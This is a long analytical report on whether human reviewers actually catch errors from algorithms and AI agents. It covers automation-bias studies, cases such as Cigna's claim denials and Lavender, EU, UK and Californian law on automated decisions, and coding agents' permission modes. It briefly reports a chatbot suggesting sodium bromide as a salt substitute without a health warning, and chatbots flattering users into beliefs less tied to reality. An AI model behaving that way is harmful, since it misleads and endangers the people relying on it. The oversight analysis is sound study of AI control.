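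How much a doctor benefits from a model's advice depends on what the doctor already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. The less experienced physicians gained much less when the model's answers were biased. People who benefit most from advice often lack the knowledge to tell when it's wrong.

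Influence can be harder to detect in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They treat this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial planted no errors, so it can't show what the doctors would have done with a bad suggestion.

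### People who overrode the software

The best-known evidence that people catch a system's mistakes in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

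The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did. Workers did change their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

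This evidence is strong partly because nobody designed the errors to be easy to spot and the workers' decisions had real consequences. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers looked back at past decisions rather than assigning errors at random. The finding is also only a comparison of how often workers followed faulty scores and correct ones, so it doesn't mean that they caught most of the errors.

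The workers had independent information, of a kind that the students in the simulator ignored and many reviewers lack. They had heard the caller and could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their better decisions to that access, since the database held the correct welfare history even when the score left it out. The county also did not expect them to follow the score in every case, and treated it as one factor among others, such as whether somebody had recently investigated the family.

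Judges often depart from risk scores too. When American states gave judges tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, reformers expected far fewer people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that found a much smaller drop than expected, or none, largely because judges varied in how closely they followed the tools. In Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Megan Stevenson found that judges adjusted their decisions to the tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

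But overrides can also cause harm. In one study reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Maryland, where clerical errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offenders and discount mistakenly harsh ones, so the pass-through rate depended on the direction of the mistake. Anyone who credits humans with catching errors should also count the correct outputs they overturn, like the random reviewer's 475.

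### What makes people defer

De-Arteaga and colleagues survey earlier research showing that people rely more on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they are held accountable for their decisions. People also rely less on an algorithm after they see it repeat a mistake, and sometimes ignore it even when it performs better than they do, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in cockpits, where there is a correct answer that someone could check, and algorithm aversion where people predict behaviour, such as whether a student will do well or a defendant will return to court.

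The effort of checking seems to matter a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more as it gets harder to verify an answer independently. This would help explain why the child-welfare workers did well, since they could check by opening a file. It also explains the mixed results for software that gives reasons. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that only sounds plausible does not help. In one experiment cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, explanations made people accept recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

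In the radiology studies, experience gives some protection against following wrong advice, but not much when the advice is a wrong BI-RADS grade. A 2010 review, which *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* also cites, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

Skitka's second experiment tested several simple remedies on 144 students. Working in pairs, being ordered to verify every instruction, and seeing the word "Verify" beside each one made no difference. Only a lesson about automation bias helped. It lowered the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. A regulator who requires a second signature or an on-screen warning should not expect either to help much.

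Making people decide before they see the advice works better. A radiographer who has committed to an answer has to notice the disagreement and choose to change her mind. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays first and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points, or 9.6 for students, when it was wrong. That drop is much smaller than the one Dratsch and colleagues found, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The first skill on Pesapane's list in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* is reading the image before opening the AI's output. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that users trust and prefer designs that do not force them to decide first, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave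 the step out.

Users can approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that long use of AI also weakens the critical skills that oversight needs. Chiodo and colleagues expect reviewers who can only accept or halt an output to be especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and to lack the courage to stop a process.

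### Cigna's bulk denials

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company considered the treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Internal documents that ProPublica obtained show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 5,000 if they had spent a minute on each claim.

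Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors did not open patients' files. One said a doctor could submit 50 denials at once in about ten seconds. Patients have since sued in California, alleging that the doctors did not individually review claims as the law and the patients' insurance plans require. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true.

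Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes on common, low-cost procedures and does not use AI. It also says that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients whose claims Cigna denies have already had the test, so the possible harm is having to pay for it.

By ProPublica's account, a denial needed a doctor's signature, so the doctors were in the loop. If PxDx only applies a fixed list, a doctor's judgement matters most for patients with an unusual reason for a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that revealed a severe vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it until an outside reviewer overturned the decision. Nobody has published the share of the 300,000 denials that were wrong, so the pass-through rate is unknown. Appeals can't supply it either, because Cigna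 expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

### Lavender

The second arrangement concerns the Israeli military's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, described a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, interviewed anonymously, told him that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said the army authorised officers to adopt its lists after a manual check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

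The military denies this. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. No public document settles the dispute. However, in a public lecture in 2023, the head of a data-science centre in Israel's Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool for finding members of armed groups and said that people make the final decisions.

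If the officers' account is accurate, the human check did almost nothing to protect men whom the system marked by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches a wrongly marked woman, but not a man who has the wrong phone or the same name as a fighter, so the pass-through rate for wrongly marked men would be close to 100%. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked, but a sample of a few hundred gives only a rough estimate, and the officers did not say that the army attacked everyone on the list. Both sides agree that a human approved each target but disagree about what the approval involved, and the term "in the loop" fits either version.

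### When the person who takes the advice is the person harmed

The caseworker, the Cigna doctor and the intelligence officer all make decisions about other people. With a chatbot, the person who receives the advice is often the one who will suffer if it is wrong. She is in the loop, since nothing happens until she acts on the advice, for example by taking a pill or deciding not to see a doctor. She also has a strong reason to be careful, unlike someone approving a message that an AI agent will send to strangers. But she usually asked because she didn't know the answer, so she has little to check it against.

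In August 2025 doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide can cause hallucinations and paranoia, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors did not have a record of his conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride and noted that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide does replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct chemistry but dangerous when applied to food. A single case can't show how often this happens.

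People do not always follow chatbots' advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what kind of care they should seek. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some participants gave the models too little information, and some overlooked correct suggestions. The participants were only imagining the illness, and a frightened patient might read more or less carefully.

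The human in the loop made the outcome worse in the study by losing good advice, and the one in the bromide case failed to stop bad advice. Users lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad, and their satisfaction is a poor guide. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. They also cite a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in touch with reality.

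A pharmacist can refuse to dispense a dangerous dose, so a patient with a doctor's prescription gets a second opinion without asking for one. The man who ordered sodium bromide from a website dealt with nobody responsible for checking his order.

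## How the law classifies decisions based on automated advice

European and British law gives people extra rights against decisions that software makes alone, such as a right to have a person look at the case again. An organisation that can point to a human decision-maker doesn't owe them those rights. It can be unclear who made the decision when a reviewer approves almost everything the software proposes, so judges and regulators have had to settle how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as hers.

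### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

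Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the EU's highest court settled the matter in 2023 by calling the article a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains.

Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having an employee click a button before each decision takes effect. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts in law as solely automated, even though she is in the loop by the do-nothing test because nothing happens until she clicks.

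The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had blocked. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand, but it did not show that this was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the judges rejected the company's "human in the loop" defence. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had wrongly refused to give three of the four drivers the information they requested about the decisions.

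To satisfy this test, a company needs records of which documents reviewers opened, how long they spent, whom they contacted and how often they changed the outcome. Uber's failure to produce such evidence counted against it, which matters because drivers can't see how the company's reviewers work.

### A credit score as a decision

Credit scoring is harder to classify because one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

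A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency's scores predict behaviour such as repaying a loan, on the assumption that a person will behave like others who share her characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. When Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

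The Wiesbaden judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU (2023) held that it is, under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To assess the score's effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient.

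The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also get around Article 22 by dividing the work this way.

This argument is more convincing on why OQ needed protection than on why a score is a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) similarly says it is clear that Article 22 covers refusals of credit and that SCHUFA's scores are automatic, but less clear that a score is a decision. It adds that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave.

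The bank's loan officer adds little protection in such a case. She may have to approve every loan, but an applicant whose file she never opens gets no money. She is therefore in the loop for granting loans but not for refusing them, which is the decision that harms OQ.

Under the ruling, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if it falls under one of the three exceptions. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the Wiesbaden court had to determine whether a German statute on scoring provides a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts because the statute regulates how a score is used, not how it is calculated.

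### Measuring reliance

In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score had a determining role where lenders followed it "in almost all cases", but the Court set no minimum and prescribed no method for measuring how often they must do so. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* observes that the classification depends mainly on the lenders' behaviour. Oddly, the same agency score could therefore be a decision at a bank that follows it closely and only information at one that doesn't.

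As with approval rates for benefit stops, a high refusal rate is weak evidence by itself, because many applicants who score below a bank's cutoff may also have unpaid debts that a loan officer would have noticed without the score.

A better method is to compare applicants just below the cutoff with applicants just above it, who should be similar in most other ways. If the bank refuses 90% of the first group and 15% of the second, the score accounts for most of the 75-point gap. If the rates are 40% and 35%, loan officers are evidently weighing other things. Only the bank and the agency have the records needed to compare these rates, so a lot depends on whether a judge expects the company to produce them.

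Even good evidence of reliance shows only how often the lender follows the score. An applicant with a wrong score needs to know the pass-through rate, meaning how often wrong scores lead to wrong decisions, and the SCHUFA test does not require evidence of that.

### Decisions since SCHUFA

Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), ruled on an algorithm that the public employment service used to assess jobseekers. Objectors argued that the service had no suitable legal basis for the algorithm and that its use was an automated decision. They conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to the service's advisers, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the service, that nobody could check compliance, and that some advisers might rely on the algorithm's profile alone.

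The Austrian court adopted the CJEU's test, under which profiling is itself a decision if it substantially guides what someone else then does. SCHUFA concerned a chain of separate companies, whereas here the advisers worked for the employment service. The court repeated the test in a June 2026 ruling based on the same line of cases (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

Regulators have applied the ruling to credit agencies. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data-protection authority barred the agency KSV1870 from calculating and sending out a complainant's score for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The Hamburg authority also ruled on automated decisions in the financial sector that year.

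Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a case before the CJEU in which a customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that such customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, but not the algorithm itself. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* adds that the Court saw the explanation as a way for people to use their other rights, since they need to understand a decision before they can contest it or put their case to a human reviewer.

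The largest penalty came in a simpler case, in which Uber deactivated drivers' accounts automatically. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

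Uber disputes part of this and has since appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also said that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that its policies included human reviews and a way to dispute a suspension, and that low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. But even a short suspension stops a driver's income at once, so a reviewer who restores the account later was not in or on the loop for the suspension.

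### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that usually make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit assessment and deciding who is entitled to public benefits.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. This applies to systems meant to perform a narrow procedural task (which could include sorting benefit claims by type of form), improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it could not apply to software that rates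 benefit claimants for fraud.

The developer assesses whether its system qualifies and must document the assessment before selling the system. The assessment covers what the developer intends the system to do, whereas the decision in SCHUFA depended on what lenders did with the score. Actual use can differ from intended use. A program that summarises claimants' letters may look like preparation, but a caseworker who stops reading the letters will depend entirely on the summaries.

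Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly if the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

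The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a system can fall under these rules even if a person formally makes the final decision. It advises businesses to check whether reviewers have enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. A developer can show this with design documents, training records and a working override, but these don't prove that reviewers will notice a wrong output. In Skitka's study, students still followed many wrong instructions after a lesson about automation bias.

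For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The students in Skitka's study did no better in pairs than alone, although two trained officers who check separately might do better than one.

Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act for taking a simplistic view of the human in the loop. Neither article distinguishes a reviewer who can only accept or halt an output from one whose answers shape it.

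The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

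Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a person reviews it and has discretion to change it, rather than rubber-stamping it. The ICO's recruitment manager had that discretion but did not use it for the "red" candidates, so an organisation needs evidence of how individual decisions were made, as well as a job description that gives reviewers authority to change them.

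The details are still unsettled. The ICO opened a consultation on its guidance on 31 March 2026. DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) expected a statutory code of practice later in the year, and reported that the ICO may prioritise enforcement where automated systems lack transparency or meaningful human intervention.

In Britain the classification now mainly determines which safeguards a person gets. The government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, lists these safeguards as information about the decision, a chance to make representations and challenge it, and human intervention. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) warns that Uber's process might still have been illegal in Britain, because a company relying on its own legitimate interests must provide these safeguards.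 Police and other law-enforcement bodies can skip them for limited reasons such as national security, provided a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

California's privacy regulations use a narrower definition, which covers technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

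A 2024 draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, including a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The regulator dropped that provision, which was close to the SCHUFA test, in 2025. Under the final text, a lender can follow a score nearly every time without triggering the rules, as long as its employees understand the score, look at the rest of the file and can decide otherwise.

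The California regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, hiring and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must notify people before using it, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

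### The benefits office under each set of rules

Suppose the benefits office can run its fraud software in three ways. A caseworker can read each file and decide whether to stop the payment. She can approve each stop within seconds after seeing only a fraud score. Or the software can stop payments by itself while caseworkers hear appeals.

| Rules | Caseworker reads each file | Caseworker approves from the score alone | Software stops payments; caseworkers hear appeals |
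|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human decision, unless the score plays a determining role | Automated; unlawful without an exception | Automated; unlawful without an exception |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk; oversight could comply | High-risk; the caseworker probably can't oversee it effectively | High-risk; oversight during use is missing |
| UK rules | Human decision | Automated; allowed with safeguards | Automated; allowed with safeguards |
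| California rules, if a private lender worked this way | Human decision | Automated; notice and other rights apply | Automated; notice and other rights apply |

California's rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover the office itself. In Britain, stricter conditions apply if the software uses health data, as it might for disability payments.

An EU country could authorise the office's automatic stops by law. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which national law may allow automated decisions. The CJEU ruled in SCHUFA that such a law must require appropriate statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the right to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The GDPR applies to each decision separately, so a company whose software filters job applicants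 can't justify the software's rejections by pointing to the recruiters who considered everyone else.

The office has a reason to prefer the caseworker who reads each file, apart from any help she gives claimants, because they lose the special rights that come with automated decisions once hers count as human. Crootof and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage, or arranging one's affairs to fall under a lighter rule, among the ways law encourages organisations to put a human in the loop. The caseworker may still approve many wrong stops, as human reviewers at Michigan's unemployment agency did.

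### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. Citing his survey, Crootof and colleagues report that more than forty government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, some with a person in the loop and others with a person on the loop.

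Green argues from evidence like the automation-bias experiments that people can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm by promising that its staff will catch the errors, and so avoid harder questions about whether to use the algorithm at all. When errors get through, the agency and the vendor can blame the staff. Chiodo and colleagues likewise warn that using people as a "moral crumple zone" can let a faulty system stay in use.

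One argument for the rules is that they at least make somebody responsible. If a caseworker has signed the decision, the claimant knows whom to ask for reasons, a judge can question her, and the office can't blame the computer. This is a good argument for having a person who must answer for a decision and can reverse it, but the office could provide that person on appeal, without presenting anyone as a safeguard beforehand. Responsibility can also rest with the organisation, as it did when the Dutch authority fined Uber itself rather than anyone on its risk team.

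A caseworker who approves a wrongful stop to someone's benefits can fairly be held responsible if they had time to read the file and the authority to refuse. If they had only a few seconds and a fraud score, they can be blamed for the decision but cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify relying on one for that kind of decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. The benefits office could run a trial with planted errors and publish its pass-through rate, though none of the four sets of rules specifically requires that figure. Caseworkers may be more careful during a trial than in the third year of the job, so the office would need to repeat it.

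## AI agents that change position during use

The benefits office keeps the same arrangement for its software from week to week, but someone working with an AI agent can switch from approving its actions to supervising them by pressing two keys, and may do so several times in an afternoon.

### Tool calls and permission prompts

A language model only produces text, so other software must turn that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of *tools*, which are functions such as "read this file", "run this command" or "send this email". To use one, the model writes a *tool call* containing the tool's name and its inputs, such as an email address and a message. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. A long task can take hundreds of these cycles.

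A person can step in after the model writes a tool call and before the software runs it. The Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show the user the call's inputs first. It leaves the design of that step to developers. The standard requires tool inputs to be validated but only recommends asking the user.

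Most coding agents let the user choose when the software stops for a *permission prompt*, a request for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In "accept edits" mode, it changes files in the user's working folder without asking but still asks before most other commands. In bypass mode, it asks about almost nothing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar settings. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the user can make it ask before every command that isn't on a trusted list, only when it needs to leave a restricted area, or never.

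By the do-nothing test, a permission prompt puts the user in the loop, because the command doesn't run if she ignores it. Without a prompt, her position depends on whether she is supervising the agent and could stop the effect within the reaction window. Many tool calls finish in less than a second, so a user who watches an agent in bypass mode is usually out of the loop for a call that has just run, unless she can undo it before it does harm. She is usually still on the loop for the task, because she can stop the next call.

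Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. She lets it edit files freely and has written a standing rule that lets it answer customers who reported the fault.

| What the agent does | Does it ask first? | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the checkout code in her project folder | No, but she reads the changes before publishing | On the loop: she can discard the edit before any customer sees it |
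| Installs a software package from the internet | Yes | In the loop |
| Emails customers that the fault is fixed | No | Out of the loop: the message has gone before she sees it |
| Publishes the new page | Yes | In the loop |

The session has no single position. The developer approved the new page, but if the repair fails, customers will have received a false message that nobody approved.

The name of an agent's mode is also not enough to determine its position. In manual mode, a user can add a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

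Users can also approve a plan instead of individual steps. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the problem and proposes changes. The user can accept the proposal and start automatic execution in one choice. The user is then in the loop for adopting the plan, much as the benefits manager was for the bank-account rule, but may be out of the loop for everything the agent does to carry it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the inputs of a single command. For example, the developer might approve "clear out old test orders" and never see that the command also matches last week's real orders.

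An agent can itself put the user in the loop for a choice by stopping to ask a question, but only if it asks before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a question asked after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

### What the tools allow

An agent's tools determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measures how those abilities have changed. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched public repositories for packages of tools built on the Model Context Protocol. Automated checks cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 packages, which contained 177,436 tools.

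A language model then sorted the tools into three classes. *Perception* tools read or retrieve data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the model's labels.

Stein estimated use from downloads. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, which have far more uses than a tool for a single service. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, so developers install them much more often, on average, than other tools.

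The trend is probably real, but the percentages are rough. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages to download figures. A download records an installation, not whether an agent called the tool. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package, so installing a package with eight tools that act and two that read counts as 80% action, even if the agent only reads. The figures leave out tools that run on a provider's own servers and the ready-made connections in chatbots. The starting point, November 2024, is also unusual because the protocol came out that month and there were few tools to download. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

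Stein says the three classes measure a tool's "direct impact", which differs from Chan and colleagues' directness. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a high direct impact because it moves money. A system that uses the tool still has low directness if a human mediates its actions, for example by approving every transfer. Stein makes the same distinction in saying that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools.

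The growth of action tools therefore shows that agents could do more harm if nobody checked them, but not how often people check them. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but the count doesn't depend on whether users approve each payment. Some evidence on checking comes from a survey that Stein cites, in which 68% of the organisations deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

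### How people use the settings

Anthropic can see more of this because it runs the agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two separate data sets. One came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude, and in this sample the researchers could see only individual calls.

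In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of this increase may only reflect users finding the setting they had wanted from the start. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

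In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The researchers had Claude judge both questions by reading each call and the conversation around it. Privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying data, but they compared the method with internal data where they could. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but sometimes identified a human where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit on human involvement.

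"Involved in some way" is much looser than "in the loop", since it can cover a person who approved the call, watched it, or only set the task. The share of calls with such involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

Only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. The two headline shares don't show how many of those had a human involved, which matters more for harm than either share alone. Every call also counts equally, so a programming job with 300 small edits has 300 times the weight of an agent that makes one payment. Claude couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, so the true number of irreversible actions could be lower.

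### Approving or interrupting

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents. New users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a person supervises well if she can intervene when it matters. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because the rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

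The practical case against approving each action in a long task is strong, because few people would put up with it. A user who spent ten seconds on each of 10,000 actions would need about 28 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls such approval impossible by construction, which is a little too strong, since an agent in manual mode will wait for it.

The evidence that experienced users supervise well is weaker. An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns still leaves about nine in ten uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

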